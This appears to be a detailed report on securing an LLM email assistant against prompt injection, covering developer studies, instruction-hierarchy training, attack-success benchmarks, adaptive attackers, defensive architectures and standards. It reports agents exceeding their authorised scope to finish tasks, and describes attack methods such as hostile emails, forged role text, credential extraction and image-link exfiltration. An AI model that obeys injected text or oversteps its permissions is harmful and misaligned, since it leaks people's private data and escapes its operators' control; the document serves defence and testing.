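Pan and colleagues attribute the low priority of security partly to who uses these agents. About 52% of the systems mainly served a company's own employees, and people were often available to catch mistakes. This explanation works less well for an agent that reads material from outside the company. The email assistant's users are all employees, but anyone can send them email. The systems in the study may also be better built than the average agent, because they had reached a pilot or full use and their developers had agreed to discuss them.

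### What would change developers' behaviour

These studies show what developers responded to and what they felt they lacked, but none tested a remedy. Their evidence is useful but weaker than a comparison of teams with and without a remedy.

Demands from clients and the law have the most direct support. Eleven of the IBM developers gave a risk priority because of the legal or financial consequences of breaking the rules, and the researchers name the EU's data protection law and its AI Act among the influences. Nine considered clients' concerns or current business goals. One ranked the exposure of personal data to outside tools high because "clients are always concerned" about it. When a client demands security work, that work helps to win the contract and no longer competes with the product's other goals. But developers may protect only what the client asks about. If a buyer of the email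 assistant asks only where the data is stored, the developers may not find out what a stranger's email can make the assistant do.

The case for a named owner rests on the harm developers reported when there wasn't one. Besides the 15 who described limited ownership, six described teams with conflicting priorities. The German team whose software reads customers' emails also asked for clear ownership. A named owner seems likely to help, but may not be enough. The developer whose agent relied on another team's vulnerable tool knew about the problem but could not make anyone fix it. An owner therefore needs the authority to have other teams' components changed or to hold back a release.

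Lee and colleagues also suggest a shared collection of before-and-after examples in which teams reduced a risk, and stories that show developers how a failure affects people. They say these measures work only if managers treat reducing risk as equal to commercial goals. Their interviews give some reason to think so, because stories don't change developers' deadlines.

Secure defaults would help developers who lack the time or knowledge to choose their own protections. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the documented features of 30 agents, reports that platforms for building agents tend to leave this work to their customers. Only nine of the 30 agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and another nine had no documented guardrails against harmful actions. Some products may have protections that their makers have not described, but developers are unlikely to rely on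 a safeguard they cannot find in the documentation.

Defaults also have to be simple enough that users leave them in place. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. It had many protections, but its main session ran outside the sandbox unless the user changed the settings. Its rules about who and what to allow applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence. The researchers warn that people may misconfigure such rules or weaken them to get their work done. Yan's results suggest a smaller improvement. When a developer writes a security rule, the tool could show whether any setting enforces it. Most rules would have no such setting, but the developer would at least know that they depend on the model to follow them.

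Ready-made sandboxes address the complaint about engineering effort. Eykholt and colleagues call for hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call from their own code, without first becoming experts in prompt injection. They test such systems, but they did not try this recommendation with development teams. The IBM interviews support it indirectly, because nine developers judged how hard a risk would be to reduce partly by whether a ready-made solution existed and whether they could add it without much disruption.

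Developers also seem to accept the principle of enforcing the most important limits outside the prompt, through sandboxes, minimal access, interception of tool commands and explicit human authorisation. In a survey of 80 practitioners by Lyu and colleagues, about 81% rated this approach as effective. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and checked that they had built an agent. Rating a measure as effective is much easier than finding the time to introduce it, so the figure is better evidence that developers would welcome these measures than that they use them.

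A sandbox would not fix the email assistant's main weakness. It can keep a misled agent away from the computer that runs it and from other customers' files. But the assistant has to read private mail and send replies to do its job, and harmful replies go out through the same channel as useful ones. The team would also need to limit what the assistant can send and to whom, which a general-purpose sandbox cannot do.

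## Testing whether a model keeps to its instructions

Some of the IBM developers trusted their models to follow a system prompt, and others doubted that they would. Published measurements partly support both views. The best models of 2026 follow their instructions far more often than those of 2024, but a model with a perfect score in one test can fail against a persistent attacker in another. Developers therefore cannot judge a product's risk from published figures alone and have to test the product itself.

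Models sometimes fail to follow their instructions, both under attack and in ordinary use. In ordinary use, a model may lose track of a rule, follow the wrong one of two conflicting rules, or do more than anyone asked. Because good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence of resistance to attack, a team has to measure the two separately.

### How models learn to rank instructions

Providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by authority. OpenAI's version puts the provider's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output last. An email that the assistant fetches counts as tool output.

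Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. At each level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model should follow a lower-priority instruction when it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one, and otherwise ignore it. Suppose an email assistant's system prompt forbids sending attachments to outsiders. If a supplier asks for a reply in French with the price list attached, the model may write in French but should not attach the price list.

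Taken literally, the rule lets an assistant follow instructions in fetched text as long as they don't conflict with anything ranked above them. If nobody has told the assistant to keep letters about bank details private, it may therefore comply when a stranger's request for one appears in that text. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which tool output supplies information but has no authority to issue new instructions. Developers still have to decide what the assistant may do for strangers, even when they are told that a model "respects the hierarchy".

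Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained the ranking on simple tasks. Each task has a high-priority rule (such as never revealing a PIN), an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a short program that checks whether an answer keeps to the rule. A second model, the attacker, fills the slot. It tries a message on the model in training, sees whether the answer broke the rule, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

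Training of this kind makes a model more likely to obey its instructions but cannot guarantee that it will, and the effect depends on what the training covered. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets lack conflicts between two whole goals, as opposed to details such as format, and that current models handle such conflicts poorly. The model must also work out where each piece of text came from, and the style of the text can mislead it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) examined models' internal signals and found that injected text written in the style of a role registered as that role. Attacks using forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against leading models.

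### Disobedience without an attacker

A user can innocently contradict the system prompt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 a rule in the system prompt and an opposite rule in the user's message. For example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. They combined 100 tasks with six pairs of rules and put each rule of a pair in the system prompt in turn, which made 1,200 prompts.

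Given only one rule, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the rules conflicted, average rates of following the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt helped most models, but even GPT-4o reached only 63.8% on the simpler prompts. The models often fell back on their default behaviour. For instance, all six tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, whichever the system prompt required.

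Those models are now old, and some newer ones do better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between rules and included a control in which both rules were in the user's message. A model that gives priority to the system prompt should follow a rule more often when it is in the system prompt than in the control. Only three of the eight clearly did, with the largest effect in Gemma-4-31B. Placement made no difference for some others, and at least two Llama models followed a rule less often when it was in the system prompt.

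McCauley and colleagues, at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each five times. In some conflicts the user asks outright for something forbidden, and in others the user does so by accident, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example". The models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. Among the 12 that the researchers describe in detail, the rate ranged from 98.3% for GPT-5.4 to 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. Models were good at staying on permitted topics but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

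Models can fail to follow long lists of rules even when the rules don't conflict. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of a text adventure game. They ran 100 tests on each of several models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew, although the tests involved no attacker, tools or long conversation. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 20 only 36% of the time. The real system prompts they collected contained about five such rules on average, but an email assistant that has to follow a company's policies could easily need more.

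Rules can also make a model less accurate at its task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. The top two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, each obeyed the system prompt and got the task right only 36.2% of the time. Adding a system prompt cut Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the tasks from 83.1% to 52.4%. A developer who keeps adding security rules to a prompt may therefore make the assistant worse at answering mail.

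Agents can also fail by exceeding their authority to finish a job. OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks where they could make progress by going beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The email assistant might also exceed its authority if the employee asked it for a delivery date that was not in her mail and it was able to open a colleague's mailbox. Astra's result is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

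### Disobedience caused by an attacker

The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Most published rates come from system cards, the safety reports that providers issue with new models. The table draws on OpenAI's card for Astra. For other cards and tests, it draws on accounts by VentureBeat, TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*), Schneier on Security (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026) and The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several providers.

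| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
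| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, 129 environments | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
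| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Newer models clearly resist these attacks better, but the product around a model and the model's settings also matter. Only these changed between the two rows for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent improved about sixtyfold when Anthropic switched on its safeguards, but a developer who buys access to the model for another product may not get those safeguards.

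Different tests can rank the same models differently. In OpenAI's indirect tests of the three GPT-5.6 variants, Sol did slightly worse than Terra and Luna, against which 3.32% and 2.94% of attacks succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three. OpenAI also uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train models and to test them, so its figures measure resistance to a kind of attack the models were trained on. As TechRepublic notes, these percentages are not the probability that an attacker will breach a product in use.

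Resistance also varies with what the attacker wants. McCauley and colleagues placed instructions in emails, calendars, files, web pages and the tools of three simulated agents, in 1,824 scenarios. The 32 configurations resisted the instructions in 69.6% of these scenarios on average, compared with 84.6% for conflicts with a user. They protected information in 80.3% of cases and refused to close other customers' support tickets in 94.0%, but resisted only 45.4% of the time when the injected instruction was to misreport what a document said. An email assistant built on such a model might refuse to forward a private letter but still follow an instruction in a stranger's message to give a false delivery date.

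### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can see what failed and try something else, and attackers who adapt succeed far more often than the fixed attacks do.

The model that Guo and colleagues trained scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, but attackers who could adapt still sometimes got it to break its rules. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those from its training, offered bounties for success, and let them revise their attacks as they went. The testers succeeded on 11.7% of 265 tasks, after an average of about 52 attempts per task, compared with 36.2% against the untrained version. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. An automated attacker that learned from its successes also grew steadily more effective against the trained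 model.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied how such attacks unfold over time. They put three invented credentials in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched off the model's safety filters, and had another model try to extract the credentials in rounds of ten attacks. In the first 25 rounds, some of the defended versions leaked fragments, but none leaked everything. In longer campaigns, five defences that relied wholly or partly on a model failed badly, the weakest at round 39. One that told the model to rank the system prompt above the user's text lasted until round 247. The attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly got nearly everything. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, so they have an interest in the result, but it agrees with what OpenAI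 found about its own model.

Fixed lists can also be too narrow. *SoK* sorted thousands of attacks by how they mislead a model and found that widely used benchmarks cover only some of these methods. Entrants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition, favoured the methods that those benchmarks underrepresent.

### What a clean test allows a team to claim

Suppose the developers of the email assistant send it 300 hostile messages, and it never leaks anything. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

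Even a low success rate matters because attackers can send many messages. If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 200 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At 0.1% per message, the chance is about 18%.

| Clean trials | Highest rate they leave plausible | Chance of at least one success in 200 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% |
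| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the team hasn't shown that it is. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise describes a 1% success rate in a test with an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful. If the team wrote ten messages and sent each 30 times, it has tested those ten thoroughly but learned little about any others. If each message counts as one trial, the upper bound on the share of messages that would work is about 26%.

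The outcomes of real attacks are also correlated. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some targets failed after a few attempts while others resisted almost all of them. For an assistant that resists a particular attacker well, 87% could therefore be too high. But a message that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on many others, since they share a model and a system prompt.

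An adaptive attacker causes a more serious problem, because the bound applies only to messages like those in the test and the attacker can send other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the 1,824 tool-content scenarios in IH-Benchmark, each run five times. If those roughly 9,000 trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.03%. Yet in the screen-operating test, 17.8% of single attempts against the same model succeeded. Similarly, a team that stopped Deep and colleagues' attacker after 250 messages would have seen no complete leak and calculated a bound of 1.2%, shortly before some of the defences collapsed.

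### A test procedure

The procedure below uses the email assistant as an example. It produces a figure for one version of one product, which a team needs to decide on further safeguards.

1. Define the forbidden outcome before testing, in terms that a program can check. "Leaks private data" is too vague. "Sends text from an old letter to an address outside the company" is specific enough. The team can put an invented account number in the letter and search outgoing mail for it, much as Deep and colleagues searched replies for their invented credentials. Because the assistant might paraphrase or encode the number, the team should also record every message it sends to the attacker's address. False answers need their own definition, since models that guard secrets well may still repeat lies.

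2. Test the whole product. The test should use the system prompt, mail connection, permissions, filters and settings that customers get, with a dummy mailbox so that no real mail escapes. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, planted hostile instructions in seven development tools and intercepted the commands that the tools issued. They found large differences, with strong protection in Claude Desktop and high susceptibility in Cursor. Like them, the team should check what the assistant does, because a harmless-looking summary on screen can accompany a harmful email.

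3. Repeat every trial, starting each time from a fresh copy of the mailbox. A model's output varies from run to run, so a message that fails twice may succeed on the third attempt. The team should run ordinary mail through the same test and count those failures separately. This measures disobedience without an attacker, and it exposes an assistant that looks safe only because it refuses to do its job. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless tasks that looked forbidden, their model kept to its rules slightly more often but also refused many more legitimate requests.

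4. Vary the attacks. Hostile text can sit in the body of an email, in an attachment or in an older message that the assistant finds by searching, and it can come in any language. *SoK* lists six things an attacker can manipulate: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason it gives for complying, the situation or role it describes, and the form of answer it requests. A test set should cover all six. The team should then give a person or an automated attacker a fixed budget of attempts and let them revise their messages after each result.

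5. Report the counts and the interval along with the percentage. A useful entry might read: "3 leaks in 300 trials (1%; 95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%), from 100 different messages sent three times each." That interval treats the trials as independent, so the entry should also say how many of the different messages ever succeeded. Results from the adaptive attacker belong on a separate line, with the number of attempts allowed. The entry also needs the date, the model version and the settings, because nobody can interpret the figure without them.

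6. Retest whenever the model, the system prompt, the tools or the permissions change, and at regular intervals in case the provider has updated the model without the team noticing. A safeguard tuned to one model may do nothing for the next. When McCauley and colleagues added a detailed warning about prompt injection to the system prompt, Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%. Guo and colleagues found that some added protections which helped their original model made the better-trained one both less robust and less capable.

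## Limiting what a misled model can do and recording what remains

Testing gives a team some idea of how often its assistant goes wrong. The resulting harm depends on the tools and data the assistant can use, which the team controls far better than it controls the model. David C therefore wants developers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary code or permissions enforce regardless of what the model outputs.

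### A design procedure

These steps put the NCSC's advice in the order in which a team could work through it, with the email assistant as the example.

1. List every source of text that reaches the model, and who can write to it. The assistant reads the system prompt, the employee's requests, incoming messages and attachments. It also reads subject lines, file names and whatever older mail its search returns. Older mail is easy to forget, but a stranger may have written that too.

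2. List every tool and every item of data the model can reach. The list should describe what a tool can do, which may be more than its developers intended. A "reply" function that accepts any address can write to anyone.

3. Assume that an attacker controls the model's output. David C puts the possible impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the assistant, this means someone who can read the whole mailbox and send anything in the employee's name. The team doesn't have to guess which wording would mislead the model.

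4. Remove or restrict what that attacker could misuse. If the assistant never needs to delete mail, it should not be able to. Code can fix the recipient of a reply as the person who wrote in, provided the mail system has verified the address. Only then is it worth making the model harder to mislead, for example by marking which text came from outside. David C advises developers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

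5. Log the model's full input and output, and every tool call. Attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal one early. The log will contain private mail, so the team has to restrict access to it as well.

6. Decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the team should drop the feature or build it without an LLM. A web form that asks for an order number and looks up the delivery date answers the supplier's question with no model at all.

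### Giving the model only the writer's privileges

For step 4, David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to search the employee's mail or write in her name, so an assistant reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to do either.

Applying the rule strictly removes most of the assistant's intended uses. A team can keep some of them by working out what each correspondent is entitled to know. For example, a supplier may see its own orders, so ordinary code could fetch only those orders before the model reads the supplier's message. A misled model would then have little to leak, but it could no longer answer questions that depend on other people's mail.

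*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a similar result with a computer-checked proof. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. If an injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of some private data by watching the real agent, the attacker must also be able to tell them apart by sending something to the reference agent. Otherwise, the real agent has a leak caused by injection alone. By this definition, an assistant may send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, if that is its job, but it fails if a hostile email gets it to add a password reset code.

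Dongol shows that an agent passes if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. If those tools include sending, the agent can't reply. An agent that can do nothing also passes, so a team has to check separately that the product still works. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. It covers leaks but not other harmful actions, and it does not apply to agents whose model chooses each step as it goes.

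### Three architectures and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible. Three of the patterns would suit an email assistant.

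In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. The list might include "send the order status", "send our opening hours" and "pass this to the employee". A hostile message can at most trigger the wrong action. However, the assistant can no longer write its own answers, and it passes any question the developers did not foresee to the employee.

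In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model turns the employee's request into a list of steps before it reads any mail. If she asks it to send a supplier the delivery date, the plan is to read the supplier's message, look up the order and reply to the supplier. Hostile text cannot add a step, such as writing to somebody else, but it can still change the content of a step, so the reply might contain private information. The assistant also cannot change the plan in response to what it reads, so the pattern is a poor fit for a standing request to "deal with routine questions", where the right action depends on the message.

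The dual LLM pattern uses two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them in labelled containers. For example, the quarantined model might find an order number and store it as ORDER, and the privileged model can then request the delivery date of ORDER without receiving the number. The privileged model cannot react to anything in the message. The quarantined model can still write a harmful draft and include any private data it received, so it should get only the message and the data that the sender is allowed to see.

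Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough.

### How such designs performed in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that revised its text after learning only whether earlier attempts had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted attacks. In CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the model writes a short program from the user's request, and ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from. Adapted attacks against CaMeL succeeded less than 2% of the time on all five models.

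CaMeL also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed, from 70.2% without a defence to 40.4%. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those a policy allows, lowered completion rates by no more than 7 percentage points on the three models the researchers discuss in most detail. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, however, it cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. A team therefore has to measure the effect of a defence on its own tasks.

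*AutoDojo* also gives a reason to avoid vague requests. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the task and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the content. "Deal with routine questions" is close to the second kind.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's cost comparatively modest and predicts that it will fall as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues mostly used smaller, cheaper models, which may explain part of the difference.

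*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command shell, and tested them on five models using 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither control clearly reduced the attack success rate, and Progent lowered the rate of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Shells are hard to secure with such controls because commands that look harmless can do serious damage in combination. Still, the result shows that a developer can adopt a well-known design and get little protection from it.

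*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a design meant to keep more of the agent's usefulness. One agent explores untrusted material and may pass only short hints to a second agent, which acts. The design reduced attacks while preserving much of the original agent's performance, but it has no formal guarantee, and stronger attacks might defeat it.

### Why a second model is a weaker check

Many teams have a second model inspect incoming mail or proposed replies. This can help, as it did in tests by Guo and colleagues at OpenAI. But some of the text the second model inspects comes from the attacker, so the same message may mislead both models. Code that allows replies only to the person who wrote in does not interpret the message, so the message's wording cannot change the result.

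A checker may also lack the facts it needs. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed in only one version that the assistant already had authority to act. They tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's prompt injection detector, could tell the emails apart. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure of how often a detector rates a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random email without it, where guessing scores 0.5.

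The test was deliberately hard, since neither version contained the phrases that such detectors are trained to recognise. Still, a setting stored outside the mailbox can show whether the employee really gave permission, which nothing in an email can do.

After a year of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) also argues in *Building Browser Agents* for enforcing limits in code instead of relying on the model's judgment. He considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's banking, email and company systems. He founded the company that makes the agent, so he has an interest in the approach he recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on his product.

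Deterministic safeguards can also fail. Developers may write the wrong rule or forget a route by which data can leave. Code also cannot verify that a promised delivery date is true. A checker is useful for this kind of problem, as long as the team uses it to make harm less likely and does not rely on it to limit the damage.

### Automatic sending, approval or drafts only

The email assistant could send replies by itself, send them after the employee approves, or only write drafts.

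| Mode | What a misled model can do alone | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sending | Send private or false text in the employee's name to any address the code allows | A leak or false promise that nobody sees until it has gone |
| Sending after approval | Put private or false text into a proposed reply | The employee may approve it without noticing, or a fault in the approval code may let it through |
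| Drafting only | Put private or false text into a draft | The employee may send the draft herself without noticing |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide evidence about the first mode. They gave an email assistant a tool for sending mail, but the user asked only for tasks such as a summary. Ready-made emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send something in 0.67% of cases. When a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker, writing the emails and revising them after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases, often with its first email. Many of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, and 63.3% worked on GPT-5.4.

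An attack in this experiment counted as successful if the assistant sent an email, whether or not it leaked a secret. The attacker also knew the system prompt. Even so, these figures make it hard to justify letting an assistant automatically send freely written replies from a mailbox that holds private mail and accepts messages from strangers. Automatic sending is easier to justify for a few fixed replies in which code fills in the sender's own order details.

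User approval helps only if it covers the exact message. Dongol describes an agent in which approving a reply lets the agent send one email with any content. A hostile message can then make the agent send private data instead of the approved reply. If the approval applies to a specific text, the software can send only that text. Even this version fails Dongol's stricter test, because an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether the private data matched the approved text, though that would rarely matter for ordinary email.

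The approval screen should show the real recipient and the whole reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user could miss data hidden in non-printing characters, so the code should remove those characters. They also advise against exempting internal mail from approval. An internal message can't leak data to outsiders, but it could contain a request for a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. Approval also becomes less reliable when people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

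Limiting the assistant to drafting is the safest of the three options because, without permission to send, neither a misled model nor a fault in the assistant's code can send anything. But a draft can leak data before anyone sends it. If the window that displays the draft loads images from the internet, a misled model can include an image address that contains private text, and the attacker's server receives that text when the image loads. Developers can prevent this by not loading remote content.

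### A residual-risk record

If the team chooses to require approval before sending, it should record each remaining risk in enough detail for someone else to question the decision. In the example below, the product details, test results and dates are invented, but the published figure is real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An email from outside misleads the model, which puts private text from another customer's mail into a proposed reply. The employee approves the reply without noticing. |
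| Harm | The attacker learns prices, contact details or bank details and may use them for fraud. Nobody can reliably recall the email. |
| People affected | The employee, and the customers and colleagues whose messages are in her mailbox. Most of them do not know that the assistant exists. |
| Evidence on likelihood | Our test of 2 October 2026: private text in 3 of 300 proposed replies, from 100 hostile messages sent three times each. Two of the 100 messages ever succeeded. A tester who could revise messages succeeded 4 times in 200 attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got an assistant without an approval step to send mail in 96.7% of cases. We have not measured how often employees would approve a harmful reply. |
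| Safeguards | Code fixes the recipient as the verified sender. The assistant cannot search the finance, legal or personnel folders. Approval covers the exact text. The software strips hidden characters and loads no remote images. It logs every search and reply. |
| Owner | The head of product, who can hold back a release. |
| Decision | Accept for sales and support mailboxes. Do not offer the assistant for finance, legal or personnel mailboxes. Automatic sending stays off, and customers cannot switch it on. |
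| Review date | 15 January 2027, or earlier if the model, system prompt, tools or permissions change, or if anyone reports a leak. |

The team knows roughly how often hostile text gets into a proposed reply in its own tests, but not how often an employee would let it through, so the entry on likelihood does not give a single probability. Recording this gap is more useful than a label such as "low", and it shows the team what to measure before the review.

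A false delivery date needs a separate record because it affects different people and approval protects them less well. The employee who approves the message may not know the right date herself.

### Why public records do not fill the gap

A team looking for such information in GitHub's public database of security advisories, which are notices about security faults in open-source packages, will find no field showing whether an LLM was involved. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories for LLM-related terms and found 295 published between January 2025 and January 2026. Each one lists details such as the affected package, the severity and the type of programming fault.

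The researchers had to work that out by reading about all 133 affected packages, 33 of which turned out to have little to do with LLMs. One advisory concerned spacy-llm, a package for using LLMs to process text. It was correctly classified as code injection, but that classification didn't show that an attack could run through prompt templates and text from the model.

Two of the researchers then classified a random sample of 100 advisories by hand using OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications. An advisory could fall under several headings. Forty-four involved supply-chain problems, such as faults in third-party components. Twenty involved excessive agency, in which a model has more autonomy or permissions than it should, and 18 involved prompt injection. Ten involved both excessive agency and prompt injection, the combination that makes an email assistant dangerous.

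These percentages describe faults found and disclosed in open-source packages, so they do not show how common the problems are in finished products. Classifying these faults also required some judgment, although the two coders mostly agreed.

A field for LLM involvement would make the database easier to search, but it would not add a record of the email assistant's remaining risk. An advisory usually describes a fault that the package's maintainers can fix, and about four in five of these advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them. The assistant's remaining risk comes from giving a model that works as designed access to a particular mailbox, so there may never be a patch to announce. If the assistant is a commercial product with private code, it also falls outside a database of open-source packages. Outsiders cannot look up what the assistant can access or which risks its developers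 accepted unless the developers record and disclose this.

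## What law and standards require users to be told

Employees and customers whose mail an assistant could leak will never learn which remaining risks its developers have recorded unless someone is required to tell them. In the European Union, developers must already inform users when an attacker has exploited their product, and a duty to warn users in advance begins in December 2027. Until then, the clearest instruction to warn people about a threat that developers cannot fix is in voluntary standards.

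### Voluntary standards on unresolved threats

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out in January. In April, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification, TS 104 223, based on the code. The current version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The UK government has said it will update its code to match ETSI's text.

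The code and the standard contain the same provision on threats that developers cannot resolve. Developers "shall" tell system operators about these threats, and operators "shall" tell end users. The message "should" describe the risks and their possible effects in detail and recommend what to do about them. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard and "should" marks a recommendation, so an operator could meet the requirement with one vague sentence about a threat.

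Prompt injection fits this provision well. Both documents list indirect prompt injection in their introductions as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. But their provision on threat modelling gives three other attacks as examples: data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs). A team that treats these examples as a checklist could miss indirect prompt injection, the threat most relevant to an email assistant.

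Under the standard, the assistant's developer would tell the employer that a stranger's email can mislead the model, and the employer would tell the employee. The warning can easily fail to reach the employee, for example if the IT department doesn't pass it on. ETSI has no provision for warning the customers who write to the employee in advance, though it recommends that developers and operators support such people during and after a security incident.

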